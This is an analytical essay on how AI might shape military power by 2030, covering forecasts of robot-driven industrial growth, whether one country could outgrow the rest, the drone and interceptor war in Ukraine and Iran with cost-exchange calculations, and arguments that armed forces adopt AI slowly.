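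The size of the starting stock also matters. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made as of 2025, so an eightfold increase would bring the total to fewer than 800,000. Converting existing factories could add far more. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours suggests they could instead make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots. Even a hundredth of the lower figure would be a million robots in a year, more than ten times the total so far. *AI 2027* also relies on converted factories for its million robots a month. For forecasts to 2030, the speed of conversion probably matters more than the doubling time.

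Binder's model of the transition is a useful check on the yearly doubling figures, which describe an economy that has already automated. Today's economy makes few robots and has few spare machine tools to make more. He expects that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, but total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, so if the transition started in January 2028, it would double around the beginning of 2032. A country could still build many more weapons before then, since weapons are a small part of its economy, but it would have to compete for machine tools and construction workers.

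A government would also have to choose between weapons and growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year, so over three years it would grow about 3.5-fold instead of eightfold. The other half would have to cover both weapons and everything people consume. A government that put growth first would have larger factories but fewer weapons in 2030.

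None of these authors forecasts that the number of robots will start doubling in 2028. Davidson and Hadshar attach no calendar dates to their stages. Binder says no one knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, thinks it quite likely that AI will begin to speed up its own research in the 2030s, with a fast takeoff later in that decade. On his view, robot factories would contribute nothing to the weapons of 2030. The argument that they will contribute by then depends on the early start assumed in forecasts such as *AI 2027*.

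### Permits, minerals and work that robots can't do

Binder thinks regulation will slow the build-out but probably couldn't stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would take the factories and the profits, and that if the United States held back, China might not. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a July 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder defends a forecast of roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation.

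He gives a similar answer about slow adoption, which he expects to delay the explosion by a few years at most. He calls a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast about the century, but a three-year delay, whether from slow adoption or from waiting for planning permission and grid connections, would use up the whole period from January 2028 to the end of 2030.

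Raw materials are a weaker objection over so short a period. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. Capable machines can also be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as the human body is. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so even large price rises would have little effect on overall growth, though Binder does expect cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, but conceded that manufacturers would use less as prices rose. In any case, nobody would need to mine ordinary rock by 2030.

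Energy is a more serious constraint. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies it as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because power stations take a long time to produce as much as is needed to replace them. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still grow, but would take closer to two years than one to double.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can retrain and move quickly, which is easier over decades than over three years. The argument is also weaker for rare skills, since a redundant accountant can't immediately install equipment in a chip factory.

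Most economists predict that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. Todd thinks this is because they model AI as a tool that helps workers, and he finds it hard to avoid explosive growth in a model where robots fully replace workers. He may be right about the models, but the disagreement then becomes whether such robots will exist, which calculations of doubling times can't settle. Vasco Grilo made a related criticism when he shared Moorhouse's interview on an online forum in September 2026. He wrote that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

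### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading the industrial explosion might not need to attack anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could grow until it produced over 99 per cent of the world's output.

If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects growth to accelerate after human-level AI, because a larger economy can build more robot workers and improve its technology faster. In his simplified model, a country's output is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast and a small lead keeps widening.

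Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson replies that the leader in AI might first raise its share above half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

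Supply chains are another obstacle, since no country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover how to make the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson grants that a sudden break might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level, but the rest of the world would suffer too. If its economy doubled every year or faster, the leading country could recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

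Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that rivals would catch up by copying. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, and a country that sells robots can't stop buyers from taking them apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries, as an extension of today's export controls on AI chips. If the effort failed, several countries would have robot factories, and they could produce large numbers of autonomous weapons without any one country becoming dominant.

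A country might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 members of a group of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or a binding agreement might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

Outgrowing the world would in any case take until after 2030. To reach 99 per cent of world output, a country that starts with half would have to produce 99 times as much as all other countries combined. That would take 6.6 doublings even if the others didn't grow. If its output doubled every year from January 2028, the country would get there in the summer of 2034. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in the spring of 2031. A country could gain a smaller advantage sooner. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year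 head start means four times the production, and that an automated country would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers.

Davidson considers whether a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world. If a company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If its capital doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later wrote that it would be more plausible if an AI had already improved itself far beyond human level.

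The country that leads in AI might not lead in industrial production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial race. One plausible reason is that such governments can override local objections, move workers and order companies to reinvest. Davidson also thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. All this is conjecture, and authoritarian governments could also direct investment into the wrong factories.

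Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that double a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The comparison has some basis, because countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, and it matches the lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the coalition's victory in the Gulf War. But technology improved a great deal during those 30 years, while in Binder's calculation output doubles with no new technology, because there are twice as many machines. A country that doubled its output that way could build twice as many of today's drones, a much smaller advantage than having the drones of 30 years from now.

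## The forecast of mass drones and interceptors built with present-day AI

Some forecasters expect AI to change war within a few years through very large numbers of cheap drones with modest autonomy, without needing superintelligence or robot factories. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn call the large-scale use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons "precise mass". Writing in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, they argued that the change had already begun.

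Horowitz and Kahn's main example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. It costs between $20,000 and $50,000, a fraction of the price of a cruise missile. This makes it attritable, meaning its user can afford to lose it. Russia makes its own version, and the United States copied the design in 18 months and first used its copy against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn expect precise mass to become as regular a part of war as tanks or machine guns, because commercial factories, AI and precision guidance are now easy to obtain. Yet they estimate that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding it.

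### Who makes the case, and what they sell

*Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times report from April 2026 published in The Indian Express, quotes Anduril founder Palmer Luckey as saying that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI weapons as a deterrent, for "mutually assured destruction". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, in which neither side can stop enough of the other's missiles to survive. It fits drones badly because defenders already shoot most of them down.

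Luckey also has a commercial interest, since his company, Anduril, sells drones. In March 2026 Anduril began making self-flying combat aircraft at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. American defence officials had wanted such aircraft quickly because a military parade in Beijing had convinced them that the United States was behind China. The Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, which is good evidence that governments will pay for these weapons. The evidence that China is ahead is weaker, because the officials spoke anonymously and many of the programmes are secret.

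Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls the change "the largest revolution in military affairs in history" in Noema's *AI & Drones*. He says his many trips to Ukraine overturned almost everything he thought he knew about war. He argues that the drone matters less than the system that lets an army see, decide, strike and update faster than its enemy. He made a similar case earlier in Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), which describes the war in Ukraine as the start of a new kind of warfare.

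Schmidt has a commercial interest too. According to DroneXL's *Eric Schmidt predicts AI-powered drones dominate warfare* (2024), he founded the drone company White Stork and said the war had made him a "licensed arms dealer". He also founded a company to develop Merops, an interceptor drone. The United States sent thousands of Merops units to the Middle East in 2026, though Oman Observer could not establish in *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* whether anyone had used them. Schmidt may still be right, and he has seen more of the war than most of his critics. But his superlatives are weaker evidence than prices, output and interception rates, which other people can at least try to check.

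Horowitz, a researcher rather than a manufacturer, is more restrained. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says he doesn't love the word "revolutionary" and recalls that people said much the same about precision-guided weapons in the 1990s. He also rejects the idea of an AI arms race because he sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

### From jamming to cheap interceptors

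Drones and defences against them have developed in response to each other. Most drones at the front in Ukraine depend on a link to a human pilot, so both armies jam the link. A semi-autonomous drone can finish its attack without the link. A fibre-optic cable also prevents jamming, but it tethers the drone to its operator. Jamming therefore encourages autonomy but does not make it unavoidable, and how much autonomy a small drone can carry is a separate question. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites an estimate by Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, that each round of learning on this battlefield takes about six weeks.

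Long-range drones such as the Shahed need no pilot because they fly to coordinates set before launch. Defenders can still jam the drones' navigation, but they have to shoot many down, traditionally with guided missiles that cost far more than the drones.

Iran tried to exploit this gap. According to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on Gulf states between 1 and 8 March 2026. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on the first day, then carried out between 190 and 392 strikes a day. The drones caused more disruption than direct military damage and forced defenders to use up interceptors. In OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the price difference let Iran drive up the cost of the war for the United States.

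The American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war with Iran to 1,030 at the April ceasefire, according to CSIS estimates reported in AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026). That drop of 1,300 is more than two years' output at the 2025 rate of about 600 a year. After more fighting in July, the estimate fell to between 759 and 827, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The stock of THAAD interceptors, a larger type used against ballistic missiles, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. CSIS warned in May that rebuilding these stocks could take at least three years. All these figures are estimates because the actual numbers are classified, and the Pentagon denies that it is short of munitions.

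Ballistic missiles probably account for most of the missing Patriots. The common explanation, that $4 million missiles were fired at $35,000 drones, probably accounts for only a small part of the losses. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reported that defenders generally did not use high-end interceptors against drones. The Gulf states used helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range weapons instead, and the United States had cheaper interceptors such as the Coyote. Cheap drones still tied up aircraft and crews, and some got through, including one that killed six American service members.

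Guns were much cheaper than missiles. Hvylya's *Half a million rounds for $25 million* reports a RUSI analysis of the first 16 days, in which the coalition fired about 509,500 gun rounds for some $25 million and missile interceptors worth at least $19 billion. The comparison overstates the guns' value, because they protect only a small area and can't replace Patriots against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon spent more than $1 billion researching lasers and similar weapons in fiscal year 2024, hoping for shots that cost $3 each, but Oman Observer counts this among the failed attempts at cheap defence.

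Ukraine, which has far fewer Patriots, turned to interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. In late 2025 the Kyiv Independent reported that they were piloted and were too slow and light to stop missiles. Their main benefit is saving air-defense missiles for targets that only those missiles can hit.

### Interceptor output and success rates

In July 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, set a goal of about 1,000 interceptors a day, but in the autumn he promised only 500 to 800 a day for November. By December the armed forces were receiving nearly 950 a day, according to Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, in ArmyInform's *Almost 950 per day* (2025). UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* later quoted him as saying that production exceeded 1,500 a day in December and January. The National Security and Defense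 Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* gives a total of 100,000 for the year, from more than 20 companies.

Output kept growing in 2026. In April, Mykhailo Fedorov, Shmyhal's successor, said that Ukraine had obtained twice as many interceptors in four months as in all of 2025, and could make two to three times as many as its forces needed (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months*, 2026). By comparison, Britain was aiming to make 2,000 a month for Ukraine (United24 Media, *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production*).

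Estimates of interceptors' success rate are fairly consistent. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says more than 60 per cent of missions succeed, and United24 Media quotes Zelensky as giving an average of 68 per cent. Estimates of their share of air defence kills vary more, partly because the estimates cover different places and kinds of drone. United24 Media reports that interceptors account for 30 per cent of Ukraine's air defence kills, while Just Security reports that they made 70 per cent of the Shahed kills in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

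The totals for drones shot down are harder to reconcile. Fedorov said interceptors brought down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types in March alone. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, gives just over 3,500 by May. Fedorov's figure probably includes small drones near the front. If Ukraine obtained 200,000 interceptors in four months, or 50,000 a month, then 33,000 kills in March would mean about two kills for every three interceptors, which fits the claimed success rate. But the figures all come from the same government, which has an interest in how effective the interceptors appear. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) describes Ukraine as a potential supplier of interceptors to its allies.

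### Russia's answer was speed

By spring 2026 the interceptors seemed to be beating the drones. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in the week of 11 to 17 May, but Ukraine shot down a large share of them, and Russian launches then fell noticeably. Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which fly much faster than the propeller version. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. Ukraine could make more interceptors than it needed, but they were built to catch slower drones.

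In October the Ukrainian military counted 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds and said it had destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* puts the rate at 66 per cent for jet Shaheds and 89 per cent for conventional ones, so a jet Shahed was about three times as likely to get through. Figures published on 30 September showed a record 84 per cent of jet Shaheds stopped, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*.

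The defence had improved again by late November. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reported that Ukraine stopped 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, including 77.4 per cent of the 1,126 jet drones and 91 per cent of the rest. These rates cover every kind of defence, including fighter aircraft, missiles and jamming, so they don't show how well interceptor drones did against jet drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones got through, compared with about 70 others. If Ukraine had stopped jet drones as often as the others, about 170 drones would have got through, so the switch to jets nearly doubled the number.

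Russia also changes routes and altitudes and uses decoys, which make defenders waste interceptors on drones that pose little or no threat. Its drone numbers have grown less than Ukraine feared. In March, Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026) quoted Zelensky as saying that Russia was using 350 to 500 drones a day, wanted 600 to 800 during 2026 and ultimately aimed for 1,000. In the November week the average was 273 a day, including decoys. Russia may be saving drones for larger attacks, or the jets may have replaced a larger number of slower drones.

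Nearer the front, the drones are much cheaper. Russia used 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones between 29 October and 4 November, and Ukraine says it brought down 7,225 of them, about 91 per cent. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) cautions that the rate alone can't show whether the defence was efficient, because the military didn't say what it used to stop the drones or where. This matters most for the Molniya, which costs less than an interceptor.

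| Weapon | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya attack drone | $1,500 | Libertad Digital |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | CSIS, Euromaidan Press |
| Shahed-136 attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Lancet attack drone | Up to $68,000 | Libertad Digital |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | Horowitz and Kahn |

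The price of a Shahed is disputed. United24 Media says Russia's version can cost more than $100,000, which would make cheap interceptors look like even better value.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 drones in a day, the number Zelensky says Russia is aiming for, and each interceptor independently has a 70 per cent chance of stopping its target.

If the defender sends two interceptors together at each of 1,000 drones, it uses 2,000 interceptors, and a drone gets through only when both miss. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so 90 drones get through.

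If the defender sends a second interceptor only after a miss, the first 1,000 interceptors stop 700 drones. Another 300 interceptors target the remaining 300 drones and stop 210. Again 90 drones get through, but the defender has used only 1,300 interceptors. The table also shows the results for one and three interceptors per drone, at $4,000 per interceptor.

| Interceptors sent at each drone | Interceptors used | Drones that get through | Cost |
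|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 300 | $4.0 million |
| Two at once | 2,000 | 90 | $8.0 million |
| A second only after a miss | 1,300 | 90 | $5.2 million |
| Three at once | 3,000 | 27 | $12.0 million |
| Up to three, each after a miss | 1,390 | 27 | $5.6 million |

Zelensky estimated that stopping 1,000 drones a day would take 2,000 to 3,000 interceptors, at a cost of about $10,000 per Shahed, so he seems to have assumed that Ukraine would send two or three at each one at once. A country making 1,500 interceptors a day could keep up if it fired again only after a miss, but would run short if it always fired two. Even then, the interceptors would have to be in the right places, since an attacker can send most of its drones at one city.

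A jet-powered drone's speed makes each interceptor more likely to miss and leaves the defender less time to see whether the first one hit before firing another. American forces also have to choose between firing one interceptor and waiting or firing two at once, but their interceptors are much more expensive. According to TRT World, US military protocol requires a destroyer to fire at least two Standard Missile 2 interceptors at each target.

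The assumption of independence favours the defender, because bad weather or a new type of drone could make both interceptors miss. In the extreme case, where every later interceptor fails if the first one did, 300 drones get through however many interceptors the defender sends. The real figure would presumably be between 90 and 300. The result also depends heavily on the success rate. At 60 per cent, near the bottom of the official range, 160 drones would get through two independent interceptors, rather than 90.

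### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost. In the example, firing again only after a miss costs $5.2 million and stops 910 drones, or about $5,700 per drone. If each drone cost $35,000, the ratio is 0.16. Firing two interceptors at once gives 0.25, and a single Patriot that hit such a drone would give about 114. Against the cheaper Molniya, even firing interceptor drones again only after a miss gives a ratio of nearly 4, meaning the defender spends almost four times what the attacking drone cost.

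Some analysts treat the cost ratio as close to decisive. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American group that campaigns for missile defence, argues that a defender who shoots down most of the drones still loses if every kill costs 10 to 100 times the price of the target. Tom Karako of CSIS disagrees, saying in Breaking Defense's *Iran's targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a 'big freaking deal'* (2026) that what matters is "achieving operational success", not the cost per round.

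Karako has the better of this argument, because the ratio ignores what the drone would have destroyed. A defender should compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it can expect to prevent:

chance of stopping the drone × damage the drone would do > price of the interceptor

A $4,000 interceptor with a 70 per cent chance of success is worth firing at any drone likely to do more than about $5,700 of damage, whatever the drone cost. A $4 million Patriot with a 90 per cent chance (an illustrative figure) is worth firing at a drone likely to do more than about $4.4 million of damage. Most drones would do less than that, but one heading for a valuable radar or a crowded barracks could do more.

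A good ratio can be misleading too. If every drone that gets through does $500,000 of damage, 1,000 drones would do $500 million of damage without any defence. With 1,300 interceptors, 90 drones get through and do $45 million of damage, so the defender loses about $50 million including the interceptors. The defence saves about $450 million, but the attacker spent only $35 million, so the defender still loses more than the attacker despite a ratio of 0.16. On the same assumptions, spending another $360,000 on a third interceptor for each of the 90 drones would stop 63 of them and prevent a further $31.5 million of damage.

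Prices are also a poor guide to which interceptor to fire when stocks are short. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD for stopping ballistic missiles, so firing a Patriot at a drone may let a missile through later and lead to more damage. An expert quoted in Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* says that capacity is even more important than low cost.

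Shortages had already changed how defenders behaved. A study reported by Fox News found signs that Israel was rationing interceptors and letting some cluster munitions through to save its more advanced interceptors. Mark Cancian, one of the CSIS analysts behind the stock estimates, told AP that American forces might fire fewer missiles at each incoming weapon, which would slightly increase the chance of one getting through.

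The ratio also leaves out radars, software, communications and trained crews, which CSIS considers essential to Ukraine's success with interceptors. Their costs are mostly fixed, so they matter less as attacks grow. A defender can also destroy drones before launch, which Horowitz and Kahn think is why attacking Iran's launch sites was such a high priority.

### What this implies for 2028 to 2030

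Schmidt and Luckey are clearer about the direction of change than about dates. The predictions quoted above include no estimate of how many autonomous weapons any country will have in 2028 or 2030. CSIS comes closest to a dated forecast, estimating that rebuilding American missile stocks will take at least three years, which from May 2026 means the middle of 2029 or later. Until then the United States will have a strong reason to buy cheap interceptors, whether or not AI improves.

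Past targets have a mixed record. Ukraine met its goal of 1,000 interceptors a day about five months after Zelensky set it, which is very fast for military production. Russia did much worse with its 2014 goal of making 30 per cent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. Most of the drones in Ukraine still had human pilots when that deadline arrived.

Short trends are also risky to extrapolate. In spring 2026 Fedorov said that Russia's Shahed launches were increasing by 35 per cent a month, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. At that rate, launches would have grown 37-fold in a year. Instead, they fell after May, and Russia changed the drone. If one round of adaptation takes six weeks, about 35 more could fit between the start of December 2026 and the end of 2030, so nobody can say with much confidence whether drones or interceptors will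 be ahead by then. Large stocks may not help much if they become obsolete as quickly as Ukraine's slower interceptors did. The Hoover Institution argues that cheap weapons add to combat power only if armed forces can replace and modify them quickly.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, expects a much slower change. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that swarm warfare would probably arrive "over the next several decades". He defines a swarm as many drones that share information, divide the work and adapt together without human direction. Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not cooperate. He says 10,000 drones that each find their own target would be very different from 10,000 working together.

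Scharre's forecast is compatible with a huge number of drones in 2030, because drones can be used in large numbers without cooperating with each other or having much autonomy. A Shahed that flies to coordinates chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is an interceptor with a pilot. The wars in Ukraine and Iran give very strong evidence for mass drones and mass interceptors, which already exist, but much weaker evidence for mass autonomous weapons. There are signs of movement toward autonomous weapons. American officials say that Russia is building Lancets that can pick their own targets and that China is developing groups of dozens of drones that coordinate attacks without human input. CSIS recommends onboard AI that would let interceptors recognise targets and divide them among themselves.

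Even huge numbers of drones on both sides might not decide a war. Scharre notes that the front in Ukraine has barely moved, partly because drones let each side see the other gathering for an attack. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries have too much faith that machines will replace masses of soldiers, and predicts that wars fought with machines will be easier to start, harder to finish and no less messy. Scharre expects competition to eventually push people out of some decisions, since an army that waits for human approval could lose to a faster one. But he thinks the pace will depend on what works in battle, and that armed forces are often slow to change until they have fought a war.

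## The case that militaries will adopt AI slowly

People who expect slow adoption doubt that many autonomous weapons will be in service by the end of 2030, however good AI becomes. They argue that armed forces have to reorganise before they can use a new technology well, and that reorganising usually takes much longer than building the technology.

### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, set out adoption-capacity theory, which says a state can adopt a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Some states will look for alternatives, such as alliances, if an innovation is too expensive. Fewer will adopt an innovation that requires deep organisational change, even among those that can afford it.

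Many armies have drones partly because some drones are cheap. Reorganising an army to rely on them is much harder than buying them, because it requires more technicians, new supply chains and senior officers willing to give up the aircraft on which they built their careers. The theory therefore suggests that many countries will own autonomous drones before more than a few use them well.

The theory is harder to turn into a forecast, because organisational capacity is difficult to measure in advance. When Horowitz applied it to terrorist groups that adopted suicide bombing, he used a group's age to judge how flexible it was. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF thought size was a better guide. The American and Chinese armies both look fairly rigid by either measure, so the measures don't help much in predicting which army would adopt AI faster.

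Horowitz is sceptical about only some kinds of military AI. In his article with Kahn, he says the shift to mass drones has already begun. In 2018 he suggested that AI might spread quickly between armies if companies kept leading its development and military algorithms stayed close to commercial ones, though he gave reasons why this might not happen.

### How electricity changed armies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity rather than with a single weapon such as the submarine. It classes AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around them. Such a technology affects a military directly, through many separate applications, and indirectly, by making the industry that supports it more productive. Ding and Dafoe expect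 both effects to take decades.

Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building to suit. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

Militaries took a similarly long time to adopt electricity. The French used searchlights when the Prussians besieged Paris in 1870. Russian forces used electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, and by 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one electric trigger. Ding and Dafoe date the end of the process to the Second World War, about 70 years after the dynamo of 1871. By then, armed forces were using electricity for a wide range of purposes.

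Military adoption of AI could be dated from 2017, when the Pentagon began developing Maven, a system that helps find targets. By that count, 2030 is year 13. The equivalent year for electricity was 1884, three decades before half the British fleet had electric triggers.

But militaries adopted some electrical devices quickly. Once the French had shown what searchlights could do, other countries soon bought them. Particular devices can spread within a few years even when the whole transformation takes 70. Large numbers of autonomous drones in 2030 might similarly be an early, visible use of a technology that changes armies much more later. The electricity analogy is good evidence against the claim that AI will have transformed warfare by 2030, but much weaker evidence against the claim that one type of AI weapon will be common by then.

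Ding and Dafoe also doubt that general-purpose technologies make armies more equal. Russia was a pioneer of electronic warfare but couldn't take full advantage of electricity because its electrical industry was too small. It took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Ding and Dafoe's historical argument as a reason to doubt that AI advances will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

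### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish progress in AI from its adoption, which they think will take decades.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

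Even when a technology is easy to adopt, people may not use it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures come from a survey more than two years old, so they are better evidence that people can try a technology without relying on it than of how much they use AI today.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because of its classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", although a drone that chooses whom to kill seems a clear example of a task where mistakes have serious consequences. They restated their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* as one about the labour market. Some of their reasons may apply to armies too, but quoting them as forecasting slow military adoption would misrepresent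 them.

Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, disagrees that militaries will adopt AI slowly. His 2026 paper, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that armed forces lack much of what makes companies cautious. Rivalry rewards whoever adopts first, while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear most of the harm from failures. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, exercises that don't make enough use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. Israel's AI tools raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

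These are good examples of fast adoption, but most involve software that helps people choose targets and runs on computers that armed forces already own or can easily buy. Sullivan's argument also better explains why armies buy quickly than whether they use what they buy. If an institution can hide its failures, it can keep a bad system for years.

### Eight barriers in the American military

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer at the research group GovAI, gives a much more detailed account in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, written for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026. He uses autonomous drones as a case study and draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and considers how a total war with an equal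 adversary such as China would affect them.

| Barrier | Example | What total war would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry much computing power | More money and talent, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers prefer the crewed aircraft they know | Resistance at first, then acceptance |
| Bureaucracy | Separate offices manage parts of one weapon | Much faster decisions |
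| Politics | Congress stops the Air Force retiring an old drone | Most opposition would disappear |
| Industry | Manufacturers depend on Chinese parts | Higher output, but some parts would stay scarce |
| Testing | Trials can take years | Faster trials, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Units need new training, doctrine and supplies | More urgency, but the work would stay complex |
| Oversight | People must approve missions and attacks | Some faster approvals, but commanders would keep their authority |

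Steckler concludes that total war would reduce most, but not all, of these barriers. The political and bureaucratic ones would probably weaken first. For example, the United States set up a board to direct war production within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Integration would take longer. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival. The first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Haste also causes problems. American factories began making the B-29 bomber before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. Steckler infers that what an army has built and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one.

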